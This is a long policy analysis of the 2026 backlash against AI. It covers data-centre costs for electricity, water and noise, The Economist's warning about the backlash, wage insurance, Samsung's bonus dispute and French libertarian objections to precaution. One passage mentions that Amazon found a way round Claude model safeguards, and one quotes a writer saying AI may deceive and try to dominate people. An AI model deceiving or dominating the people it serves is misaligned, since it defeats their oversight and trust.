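Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Leaving fuel aside, it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Then a data centre starts buying another 2 billion a year.

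- If the existing plants and lines can cope, 12 billion kilowatt-hours now cover the same $1 billion, and the price falls to 8.3 cents.
- If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new equipment and charges everyone the same rate, the price rises to 11.7 cents.
- If the data centre pays the extra $400 million itself, other customers pay no more than before. They pay less if it also contributes to the original $1 billion.

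Another risk is that the utility builds the equipment, the data centre closes early or never opens, and the remaining customers have to pay for the equipment.

The best national study suggests that growth in electricity demand has usually helped to restrain prices. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024, and reported in 2025 that prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. They warned that this might not continue. Many grids had spare capacity in those years, and a data centre that arrives after that capacity is used up is more likely to raise prices.

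Data centres seem to have raised electricity costs in PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in future, and when supply is tight the price rises for every buyer. Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent monitor, estimated in January 2026 that data centres had added $23.1 billion to the cost of three annual auctions. This is about $115 a year for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it directly. The estimate includes data centres that existed only in forecasts.

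Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, is in PJM. Its legislature's research agency, JLARC, found in December 2024 that data centres had so far paid their share of costs. But it estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation.

Residents' fears about higher bills are well founded in PJM and less clearly so elsewhere. But a town's moratorium does little to protect its residents from higher bills, because they will still pay the higher auction prices if the developer builds in the next county.

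### Water

Data centres use little water nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, roughly 3% of what American golf courses use for irrigation. The power plants that supplied them consumed about 12 times as much, though often far from the data centres. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, which is otherwise sympathetic to the residents, says complaints about water have often been overstated.

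Data centres can strain a town's water supply even if their national water use is small. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Bloomberg found in a 2025 analysis that about two-thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 were in places where water was already scarce. Jeffrey's comparison with her town is also plausible. A town of 10,000 people uses roughly a million gallons a day, and a very large data centre that cools its computers by evaporation can need as much in hot weather.

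Developers can choose other cooling systems. A closed loop reuses the same water and needs little more after the first filling, but it generally uses more electricity. Pressure from residents can change that choice. Residents near Santiago, Chile, opposed a Google data centre during a long drought, and in 2024 an environmental court partly reversed its permit. Google then said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

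Whether a data centre's water use is a serious problem depends on its location and cooling system, and residents often can't find out enough about either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* attributes the loss of public trust partly to the lack of monitoring, and recommends that Colorado require reports on water and electricity use.

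### Noise and health

Data centres make noise because fans and chillers run day and night to cool the computers. JLARC found that the constant low hum had become a problem for people near some sites in Virginia. Research on road traffic has shown that long-term noise at night disturbs sleep and is associated with heart disease, so similar effects are plausible in homes close enough to a data centre. But no large study seems to have compared people who live near data centres with similar people who don't.

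A more specific claim is that infrasound, which is too low to hear, causes insomnia, headaches and anxiety. Platformer lists these symptoms as a real harm of data centres, but the evidence is weak. In an Australian experiment published in 2023, 37 people spent 72 hours in a sleep laboratory with simulated wind-turbine infrasound, which had no measurable effect on their sleep or health. The experiment was too short to rule out effects from living beside a data centre for years, but people who report symptoms may well be reacting to the noise they can hear.

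Air pollution from data centres depends mainly on where their electricity comes from. Most have diesel generators that run only for tests and power cuts. Pollution is a bigger problem when a company generates its own power from gas on site, as xAI did in Memphis. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would use gas in fuel cells, and its application allows for 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Carbon dioxide warms the climate but does not harm neighbours' lungs as soot and nitrogen oxides do.

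Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated in 2024 that air pollution linked to American data centres could cost more than $20 billion a year in illness and early deaths by 2030. They calculated this from expected emissions and did not study patients. Much of the harm in their model comes from distant power plants, so the people harmed may not be the ones who attend local planning hearings.

### Jobs and tax breaks

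Kiowa County Press' *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows* reports supporters' argument that data centres bring jobs and tax revenue, which towns give up by blocking them. Construction does employ many people, at least for a year or two. JLARC found that a typical large data centre in Virginia needs up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it is running.

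In Saline Township, the companies promise 2,500 construction jobs, 450 jobs on the site and 1,500 across the county, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). The 450 on-site jobs would be a lot for a community of that size, though many will presumably go to people from elsewhere. Each would take about $96 million of investment. The county-wide figure is the hardest to check, because companies usually estimate such jobs by assuming how much workers and suppliers will spend locally.

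Tax revenue is a better argument for data centres. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, they provided about 31% of local revenue, according to JLARC. In Saline Township, if half the property tax on the full $43 billion was worth $147 million a year, the developer would still owe more than $270 million a year after the smaller tax break. That income would fall as the computers lost value, and much of it would go to schools, the county and the state rather than to the township.

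State tax breaks are harder to defend. Virginia gave up $928 million in sales tax on data-centre equipment in the 2023 financial year. In 2024 Michigan passed a similar exemption from its 6% sales and use tax, which saves companies $600 million on every $10 billion of equipment. Such a tax break pays for itself only if the company would otherwise have built in another state. Some companies would have, since many states compete for them, but a state can easily pay for projects that would have come anyway. Residents have good reason to ask for the terms before the vote.

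### What companies now offer

Technology companies have started to offer more. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centres, and to stop asking for local property tax cuts. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centres need.

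If they keep these promises, other customers should be in the third case of the electricity example rather than the second. But the pledge is voluntary, and it doesn't determine how a regulator should divide the cost of a line that serves both a data centre and a town. Rules that regulators enforce are more reliable. Since 2025 the utility AEP Ohio has required large new data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to connect then fell by more than half, which suggests that many had been speculative.

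Paying for grid upgrades would also do little about auction prices unless the company brought enough new generation to match its demand.

Some towns have also bargained for benefits. In St. Louis, Missouri, a developer agreed to about $15 million for digital inclusion, environmental programmes and transport, along with hiring and wage targets, in return for approval. Saline Township, by contrast, negotiated its $14 million while a lawsuit was pending.

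Money can compensate people for higher bills, and better equipment can reduce noise and save water, but neither does much for residents who think officials have already made the decision. In *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, Heatmap doubts whether the industry's response will be enough to prevent more local bans. Donations can also look like attempts to buy support. A volunteer fire department in Osage County, Oklahoma, turned down $250,000 from Google because it feared losing the public's support, according to *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026).

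## The Economist's warning that the backlash could do lasting harm

The fights over data centres worry The Economist, a British weekly that generally favours free markets and new technology. On 25 June 2026 it published "The AI backlash is only getting started", an unsigned editorial giving the magazine's own view. The magazine expects opposition to grow along with the technology, and concedes that opponents are "not entirely wrong". But it fears lasting damage if governments respond by denying AI the computing power it needs or regulating it too heavily. The West could then lose economic growth and new medicines. It could also become less secure, partly because China would carry on building.

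A company that can't build a data centre has fewer computers to train models and run them for customers, so it has to raise prices, limit use or build elsewhere. One cancelled project matters little if the developer can build in the next county, but hundreds of local bans, or a national one, could raise costs everywhere.

### The comparison with mRNA vaccines

The Economist compares AI with mRNA vaccine research. An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The best-known ones protect against covid-19, and researchers are testing the same method against flu and some cancers. Many Americans came to distrust the covid vaccines, and in August 2025 the US health department, under the vaccine critic Robert F. Kennedy Jr, cancelled 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Hostility to the covid vaccines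 had spread to research on other vaccines. Research teams break up when their funding stops, and a later government can't bring them back just by restoring the money.

The comparison is imperfect. AI companies rely mainly on private money, so no minister could stop most of their work by cancelling grants. The most common fears about mRNA vaccines also contradicted the medical evidence, whereas people in the PJM region who blame data centres for their electricity bills have good evidence. Better information, which might reassure someone afraid of a vaccine, won't lower those bills.

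### Sharing the gains

The Economist's first recommendation is that governments must share the benefits of AI "as widely as possible", according to the summary of its audio article *Voters are turning on AI*. Governments could compensate people who lose out, or give everybody a share of the profits.

Wage insurance is a form of compensation. It tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. The United States had such a scheme for workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. According to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, it paid up to half the difference between the old wage and the new one, for up to two years. Suppose a 55-year-old bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year, loses her job to AI software and can find only a job that pays $40,000. Under the same rules:

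- Her pay falls by $10,000 a year.
- The insurance pays her $5,000 a year, so her income is $45,000.
- After two years she has received $10,000, and the payments stop.

The insurance also gives her a reason to go back to work sooner. Each month she holds out for her old salary, she forgoes about $3,300 in wages from the job she could have taken, or $3,750 with the insurance. She doesn't have to retrain either, as Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out. That helps, because retraining has a poor record. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) cites a study of 23 million participants in federal workforce programmes that found retraining rarely moved people into jobs less exposed to automation.

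The evidence for wage insurance is fairly good. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the age limit to compare workers who qualified with similar workers who didn't. Those who qualified were more likely to find work quickly and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time without a job. They also calculate that the scheme paid for itself, presumably because people in work pay taxes and draw fewer benefits. But in an earlier study of Virginia, Hyman and colleagues found that the employment advantage disappeared in the longer run, and that eligible workers then earned the same as others or slightly less.

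Wage insurance may suit AI less well than it suited trade. A graduate who never gets a first job has no earlier salary to insure, and a person who can't find any job receives nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests responding to a lasting fall in demand for workers with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reports that Amodei would fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI has discussed with Senator Bernie Sanders a wealth fund through which the public would own part of the AI companies.

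Plans for a trial of wage insurance emerged on the day the leader appeared. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched a nonprofit called RAISE US with more than $500 million. Its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) names Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah as its first partners, and Axios lists wage insurance among the policies they will test. If RAISE US spent $500 million on payments of $10,000, it would reach 50,000 people, which is plenty for an experiment but a tiny fraction of the country's roughly 160 million workers.

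### Rules, statistics and public services

The Economist also wants governments to strictly regulate specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological threats. For example, a developer might have to test whether its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and fix the problem before releasing the model. This rule would not affect most uses of AI. The bill ControlAI drafted would go much further, because it would ban superintelligence regardless of its intended use.

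Even a narrow rule can be clumsy. In June 2026, after Amazon reported a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering that model or the more powerful Mythos 5 to foreigners. To comply, Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The department relented once the company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that Anthropic and outside security experts disputed the danger, and that the government had no clear framework for deciding what was safe. The new safeguards also sent some routine programming tasks to a weaker model.

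The third recommendation, better measurement, would help settle some of the arguments about jobs. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) recommends more investment in statistical agencies, regular funding for surveys about AI, and reporting requirements for AI developers and other firms. A company that cut 200 jobs might have to report which tasks in those jobs AI had taken over. It might exaggerate AI's role, though, because chief executives sometimes blame AI for lay-offs, hoping to please investors. Payroll records matched with data on AI use would be harder to distort.

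Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that governments should help workers now, despite uncertainty about job losses. A wage-insurance scheme open to anyone who lost a job would work without anyone having to establish whether AI was to blame.

Finally, The Economist wants governments to use AI to improve public services. A tax office could answer simple questions in minutes, and a school could give each pupil a tutor. People would then get something from AI without paying a technology company. The benefit would depend on details such as whether the tutor gives hints or answers, as it did in the Turkish school experiment. A government's mistakes can also do more harm. The Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose whom to check, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned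 over the scandal in 2021.

### What Swedish readers learned

The Swedish business site Realtid summarised the leader a day after it appeared. *AI-kritiken växer i styrka* (Stenlund, 2026) repeated the main warning, along with the claim that protests had stopped projects worth nearly $100 billion and a poll in which about 40% of American voters wanted to ban AI in most industries. It also listed all four recommendations in one sentence.

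Stenlund left out the comparison with mRNA and the idea of wage insurance, without which "spread the gains" has little substance. He also omitted The Economist's doubts about AI's role in lay-offs and about complaints over water, and its observation that AI ranks low among the issues that decide elections. A short article has to leave things out, but these omissions would have led his readers to think the magazine considered the opponents' fears better founded, and their political power greater, than it did.

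### The Samsung dispute

The leader's example from outside the West is Samsung Electronics in South Korea, where workers demanded more pay as profits from AI soared. Samsung makes memory chips, which AI data centres need in huge quantities. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the unions wanted the company to put 15% of its operating profit into bonuses, stop capping bonuses at half of base salary, and raise wages by 7%. Management offered about 13% of profit, but only for 2026.

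Samsung's workers had a precedent in the rival chipmaker SK Hynix, which agreed in September 2025 to pay its staff 10% of operating profit for ten years, with no cap. A one-day walkout at Samsung in April reportedly cut memory production by 18% during the affected shift, and nearly 45,000 workers planned to strike for 18 days from 21 May.

The government mediated a deal that averted the strike, and on 27 May, four weeks before the leader appeared, the unions announced that 74% of the 62,616 voters had approved it. Jin and Kim (2026), in *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge*, report that chip workers get a regular cash bonus of half their annual salary, and that Samsung sets aside a further 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for special bonuses in shares. Some memory workers could expect about $416,000 for the year. The payments depend on annual operating profit staying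 above 200 trillion won (about $133 billion) until 2028 and reaching 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035.

Samsung's other employees received much smaller bonuses. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) puts the average bonus at about 567 million won for memory workers, compared with 6 million won in shares for people who make phones, televisions and appliances. South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) also reports a 100-fold gap. About 18,000 members left the largest union, which lost its legal status as the majority union on 4 June. A court then refused to suspend the wage agreement, according to *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각* (권, 23 June 2026).

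The dispute has since resumed. In early December, the Korean news site iNews24 reported that members of another Samsung union had voted to reject the special bonus and prepare legal action, with more than 96% in favour on a turnout of 55%. All of that union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest. The largest union says the deal still stands.

Samsung is therefore a poor example of a backlash against AI. Its workers wanted a bigger share of the boom, and those in the chip division now have a financial interest in it lasting until 2035. Car workers at Hyundai and Kia are a better example. They want job guarantees before their employers deploy a humanoid robot called Atlas. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) quotes the Hyundai union as saying that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement".

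The dispute does show how hard it is to share the gains, since even people at the same company couldn't agree on a fair division. On 12 May the South Korean president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed sharing them more widely through a citizens' "dividend" from the AI boom, like the payments Alaska makes to its residents from oil revenue. The stock market fell by as much as 5.1% that day because investors initially thought he meant a new tax on chipmakers. Kim explained that he meant extra revenue from existing taxes, and the president's office called the proposal his personal opinion.

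### Persuasion and power

Critics can fairly complain that The Economist treats a conflict of interests as a problem of persuasion. Samsung's chip workers already knew AI was valuable, and they got their bonuses because a long strike could have cost 30 trillion to 100 trillion won, by industry estimates. The residents of Saline Township could not make a comparable threat. Faster growth and new medicines would not give those residents a vote on the data centre or give an illustrator control over her drawings. None of the four recommendations gives the residents or the illustrator a right to refuse.

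It would be unfair to say that The Economist only wants better publicity for AI, because wage insurance would give money to people who had lost income. But somebody has to pay for it, and sharing the gains is easiest to support before anyone says who will be taxed. Amodei has at least suggested taxing companies like his own, although the suggestion costs him nothing until a legislature passes it.

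Platformer worries instead that harms to the public "are growing faster than" AI companies' "plans to address them". Its main new example is the price of electronics. Data centres are buying most of the world's memory and storage chips, so everyone else pays more for them. By early July 2026 Apple had raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads by as much as 25%, and Microsoft was adding $100 to $150 to the price of an Xbox. Analysts expected the shortage to last through 2027. These increases also affect people who live nowhere near a data centre and whose jobs are safe, and wage insurance would not help them.

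Platformer doesn't measure harms and remedies on a common scale, so its claim about their relative speed is a judgement. Dearer chips are also an unusual kind of harm, because the buyer's loss is largely the seller's gain. The high memory prices that annoy someone shopping for an Xbox also pay for the bonuses at Samsung. They should ease if manufacturers build more factories, which is not true of an illustrator's lost commissions. Still, the timing favours the argument. Shoppers were already paying more in the summer of 2026, while RAISE US had only begun to organise its trials. (The newsletter's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.)

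### The "missing quadrant"

In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) proposed another way to avoid both a race to build AI and an attempt to block it. The paper places views on a square chart by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, increasing from bottom to top, and how much weight they give to bottlenecks, increasing from left to right. Bottlenecks are the slow steps, such as regulation and professional habits, between a capable model and a practical benefit.

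Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives at the top left because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics, seemingly including PauseAI, belong there too, since they also assume that everything depends on how fast AI improves. People who want technology to fit existing professions and institutions are at the bottom right. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can provide useful time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

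The three researchers put themselves at the top right and think too few others have joined them. They were announcing a new research organisation, STABL, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Their position predates the announcement. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argued that even a transformative technology such as electricity or the internet can be "normal".

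Kapoor and colleagues' example of new medicines raises a problem for The Economist's warning. If a drug takes four years to discover and six to test, using AI to cut discovery to one year would shorten patients' wait only from ten years to seven. More computing power could not bring the wait below six years without faster trials. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to work on speeding up trials, for instance by asking what prevents more testing by computer simulation. If they are right, a blocked data centre would delay new drugs less than the leader implies, and more of the delay would come from unreformed trials.

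Like The Economist, Kapoor and colleagues expect large benefits from AI, oppose attempts to keep it out, and want better evidence about its effects. On dangers, The Economist emphasises strict rules, while Kapoor and colleagues expect powerful models to remain widely available regardless of the rules. They therefore put more weight on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents. For example, a hospital that keeps its software up to date and can work without its computers for a day is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

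Many of the opponents described so far have no obvious place on the chart. For example, a farmer in Saline Township can believe that AI will transform medicine and accept that trials take years, but still not want a data centre beside her well.

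## Libertarians and AI companies who oppose new limits

The Economist accepts that some dangers of AI need strict rules. Contrepoints, the French site that mocked the boycott appeal in June, is more suspicious of rules in general. Le Monde has described the online journal, founded in 2009, as one of the most prominent libertarian sites in France. It covers the news from a *libéral* point of view, which in France means favouring free markets and a smaller state. In Contrepoints' *Rapport 2022 Donateurs* (2022), the association behind it told donors that the journal reached a million readers a month.

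AI companies also oppose many of the limits that campaigners want, but they have a commercial interest in doing so, and they don't all agree. Anthropic, for example, supported California's 2025 safety law for the most advanced models.

### Two articles in Contrepoints

Much of Philbert Carbon's short reply to the Le Monde appeal is about other petitions. He lists authors who protested the dismissal of the head of their publisher, Grasset, film workers who opposed the Canal+ group's purchase of a stake in a cinema chain, and musicians who had declared themselves "in resistance" to the far right. He then says the boycott applies the precautionary principle, which he calls the greatest brake on innovation. He grants that people must keep control of AI, but warns that restricting it in France could leave the country behind for good.

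The mockery has no bearing on whether the signatories are right. By November, Contrepoints had a petitions section of its own.

Nine days after Carbon, the lawyer Jean-Philippe Delsol took a more balanced view in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), writing that people should fear AI as much as they welcome it. He compares it with the fire that Prometheus stole from the gods, which could destroy but also let people cook and keep warm. He says that AI may deceive us and try to dominate us, but that it remains a cold mechanism without a conscience and can't replace human beings.

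Delsol bases his optimism on history. He says the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England, and the canuts, the silk weavers of Lyon, were wrong, because mechanical looms raised purchasing power and shortened working hours without creating unemployment. That is true in the long run, but the gains took decades to reach workers. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by about 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. A weaver could therefore have been right to fear for his own livelihood, even if his grandchildren ended up better off.

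Delsol also says the Ottoman Empire fell because it refused the printing press. The Ottomans restricted printing in Arabic script for a long time, but Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, a Turkish press opened in the 1720s, and the empire lasted until 1922.

### What the precautionary principle requires

Roughly, the precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious threat before scientists have proved that it is real. A French law of 1995 first defined it. That definition included the phrase "economically acceptable cost", as the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin notes, but the later constitutional version left it out. President Jacques Chirac pushed for that version, article 5 of the Charter for the Environment, which became part of the constitution in March 2005.

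Article 5 applies when damage is scientifically uncertain but could affect the environment seriously and irreversibly. Public authorities must then assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures to prevent the damage.

Suppose some scientists suspect that a new coolant used in data centres could permanently poison groundwater, while others disagree. Under article 5, the authorities would have to get the risk studied, and might restrict the coolant near wells until the results came in. They couldn't use the suspicion to ban data centres for ever. If everybody already knew the coolant was poisonous, the ordinary duty to prevent harm in article 3 would apply instead.

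The drafters wanted the text to be narrow. Kosciusko-Morizet (2004), reporting on it for the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, called it a principle of action for exceptional use under three conditions. Another 2004 report from the Assemblée specified that only public authorities should apply it.

People soon began to use the principle more loosely in public debate. In June 2010, attendees at a seminar at the Assemblée nationale heard that officials and journalists invoked it without always paying attention to its legal definition. Gélard (2014), in a report for the Senate's law committee, found that judges applied the principle reasonably but that many people thought it required them to avoid anything with a hypothetical risk. He thought this misreading discouraged officials and companies from starting research and so held back innovation. Carbon's complaint therefore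 has respectable support, although Gélard blamed the misreading and wanted to clarify the text, not repeal it.

Gélard opens his report with a case that libertarians could use. In 2010, activists destroyed 70 genetically modified vine rootstocks in Alsace. A public research institute had planted them to study their effect on soil life and to look for a remedy for a vine disease that had none. In May 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 people, ruling that the minister had authorised the trial without properly weighing the risks. The institute's president feared that such rulings could paralyse public research on modified crops. France's highest court overturned the acquittal in 2015, but the activists had already destroyed an experiment that might have reduced the uncertainty.

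### The benefits that nobody sees

A better libertarian case than Carbon's starts with an argument from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat. In 1850 he complained that people judge a policy by the effects they can see and forget the ones they can't. If an official approves a medicine that kills 100 patients, the victims can be identified and their families can sue. But if she delays a medicine that would have saved 1,000, nobody will ever know who those people were, so she has a strong incentive to be too cautious.

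Limiting a technology can cause real harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the higher prices, which led people to heat their homes less, caused more deaths than the accident.

Libertarians also argue that nobody can learn what a technology does without using it. Guillou (2026) pointed out in *L'Europe réglemente l'innovation avant de lui permettre d'exister* on 3 December that the European Union had postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 to 24 months, six days before they were due to apply. He takes the delay as an admission that the EU wrote the rules before it knew what they governed. He has a point, since the European Commission first proposed the rules in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But the Commission blamed the delay on technical standards that weren't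 ready, and companies had lobbied for more time, so the delay alone doesn't prove that the rules were misconceived.

Instead of new limits, libertarians usually favour ordinary liability, under which a company can sell what it likes but pays for the harm it does. This works well when a faulty product injures a few people and the maker can afford to compensate them. It works badly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, and not at all if human extinction leaves nobody to sue. It also works badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, which France banned only in 1997.

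A calculation shows why both sides can be right. Suppose an AI tool for diagnosing illness would save 1,000 lives a year, but has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 50,000 people before anyone noticed. A year of testing would certainly find any such flaw.

- Waiting a year costs 1,000 lives.
- It avoids a 1% chance of 50,000 deaths, or 500 deaths on average, so waiting does more harm than good.
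- If the flaw could kill 50 million people, waiting would avoid 500,000 deaths on average, and would be well worth it.

Supporters of PauseAI think superintelligence resembles the last case, while most of the uses Contrepoints defends look more like the first. The calculation also requires a probability, which people often have to guess for a new technology.

### Is a boycott a form of precaution?

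Legally, the boycott called for in Le Monde is not an application of article 5, which binds public authorities. The signatories were asking private individuals to stop using a product. Two of their main complaints, job losses and weaker thinking, are not environmental damage. They do say that data centres take green electricity that other sectors need to cut their emissions, but article 5 would require an official study of that risk and a proportionate measure, not a boycott.

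Carbon's description is fairer in the everyday sense of the words. The signatories want people to hold back until legislators act, which is a provisional response to an uncertain danger. Some of the laws they hope for might well be precautionary in the stricter sense.

A voluntary boycott is an odd thing for a libertarian to oppose. Customers who refuse to buy something they dislike are using the market as libertarians recommend. They can go back to the chatbot whenever they like, and any benefits they miss are ones they chose to give up. (One signatory, Gaspard Koenig, was known as a liberal philosopher, though Carbon calls him a former "supposed" liberal who turned ecologist.) The libertarian objection is much stronger against measures that bind people who disagree, such as a local ban on data centres or ControlAI's proposal to make developing superintelligence a crime.

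The principle has become an issue in France's 2027 presidential election. In *Edouard Philippe a changé d’avis*, Feldman (2026) recalls that he lobbied against the Charter in 2004 for the free-market politician Alain Madelin, but the right adopted it anyway. He now wants to abolish the whole text. In *Marine Le Pen, David Lisnard et Bruno Retailleau*, Cittone (2026) reports that these three right and far-right candidates would remove the principle. Lisnard has also co-written a book about AI, which Delsol (2026) praises in *Les Robots, le Pape, l’IA et nous* as a kind of campaign statement of unusual quality.

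Repeal would probably do little for AI companies. Article 5 covers environmental damage, so it has almost nothing to do with chatbots, jobs or copyright. The EU treaties also contain the principle and would still bind France.

### Jobs, growth and abundance

AI companies rarely mention the precautionary principle. They prefer to describe what people would gain.

The industry's most immediate promise is construction work. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the building of AI facilities the largest infrastructure build-out in human history and said it would create well-paid jobs for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. Most of these jobs end when construction does, so the boom lasts only while companies keep building, which gives the industry another reason to fear moratoriums.

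The promised growth is much larger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his suggestion that AI might make economies grow by 10% to 20% a year. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. At 10% it takes about seven years, and at 20% less than four. No large country has ever sustained 20% growth, and even if one did, the total would not show who received the money. Amodei also repeated his warning in the essay that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

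Elon Musk told the Davos audience that robots would eventually outnumber people and supply enough goods and services to meet everyone's needs. He did not explain how people without wages would pay for them, which worries most opponents.

Some economists support a moderate version of this optimism. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, roughly 15 million people, over about ten years. According to *Everyone agrees that you hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he expects the disruption to be temporary and AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Spread evenly, the displacement would affect 1.5 million workers a year, fewer than are already laid off or dismissed in the US in a typical month. But the losses would fall mainly on routine office work and might happen quickly. Daron Acemoglu of MIT told Goldman that he expects larger net losses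 unless companies invest more in tools that help workers instead of replacing them.

### Did AI leaders frighten the public?

The industry disagrees about why so many people reject these promises. In a podcast interview in January 2026, Huang blamed well-respected people who, he said, had done a lot of damage by telling stories about the end of the world. The economist Paul Krugman, a critic of the industry, also blames its warnings. In June he argued that executives such as Amodei and Sam Altman predicted mass job losses to impress investors and scare businesses into buying AI, and realised too late that the public was listening. He adds that employers and platforms push people to use AI whether they want it or not.

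Amodei rejects the charge. In a statement reproduced on 16 August in *5 posts tagged “ai-backlash”* (Willison, 2026), he agrees that the public has a negative view of AI but calls this "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He says people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them, and a cheerful marketing campaign won't help. He adds that most people now think the claim that AI will cure cancer is deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He fully accepts one criticism, that AI companies, including his own, have not yet delivered on their big promises.

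This answer obviously suits Amodei, since it clears him of blame and lets him keep issuing warnings. But Krugman's own evidence partly supports it. He cites a 2015 Pew Research Center finding that 71% of Americans thought technology companies were good for the country, and says most of this goodwill had gone by 2022. Amodei didn't make his prediction about office jobs until 2025.

The investor and MIT fellow Paul Kedrosky has another explanation. In a survey of 24,000 adults in 30 countries, people in nearly every country viewed AI more favourably than Americans did. Kedrosky links this to the cost of losing a job. Unemployed people receive about 67% of their old wages in Norway, 66% in France and 60% in Germany, whereas Americans often lose their health insurance along with their income. This correlation doesn't prove the cause, because the United States differs from Norway in many other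 ways. Still, people abroad have heard Amodei's and Altman's warnings too, so the warnings alone can't explain why Americans are more hostile.

Some campaigns against AI probably rely more than others on warnings from AI leaders. ControlAI quotes those leaders in the statement it asks politicians to sign, and would have a harder time without them. But illustrators were attacking image generators in 2022, before most people had heard of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and farmers who worry about what data centres will do to their wells didn't get that concern from AI executives.

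### Are the protests manufactured?

Some American conservatives say the opposition to AI is manufactured. After protesters marched past the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic in September, Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, called them "a small but vocal contingent". The T-shirts suggest that somebody planned the march, which is true of any march. To support the more serious accusation that the panic was manufactured, a critic would have to show that the marchers were paid or did not believe what they said.

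The claim about foreign influence is more detailed. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, an article from 1 October that a user reposted on the conservative forum Free Republic, makes these connections:

- Senator Bernie Sanders held an event on AI safety at the US Capitol with Chinese professors who had worked on China's AI governance.
- The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, was involved in that event, and had offered a fellowship for research on US-China AI governance.
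- A senior researcher at Nanjing University, Xiaohu Zhu, endorsed a statement from the institute. So did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Stephen Fry.
- Zhu also belongs to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group based in Rome that wants a treaty between China and the United States. PauseAI US is a member too.

Greenfield cites shared events, signatures and memberships, but no payment from China or instruction from its government. People who want a treaty with China have to talk to Chinese experts, just as American scientists talked to Soviet ones about nuclear weapons. The coalition takes its name from a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected.

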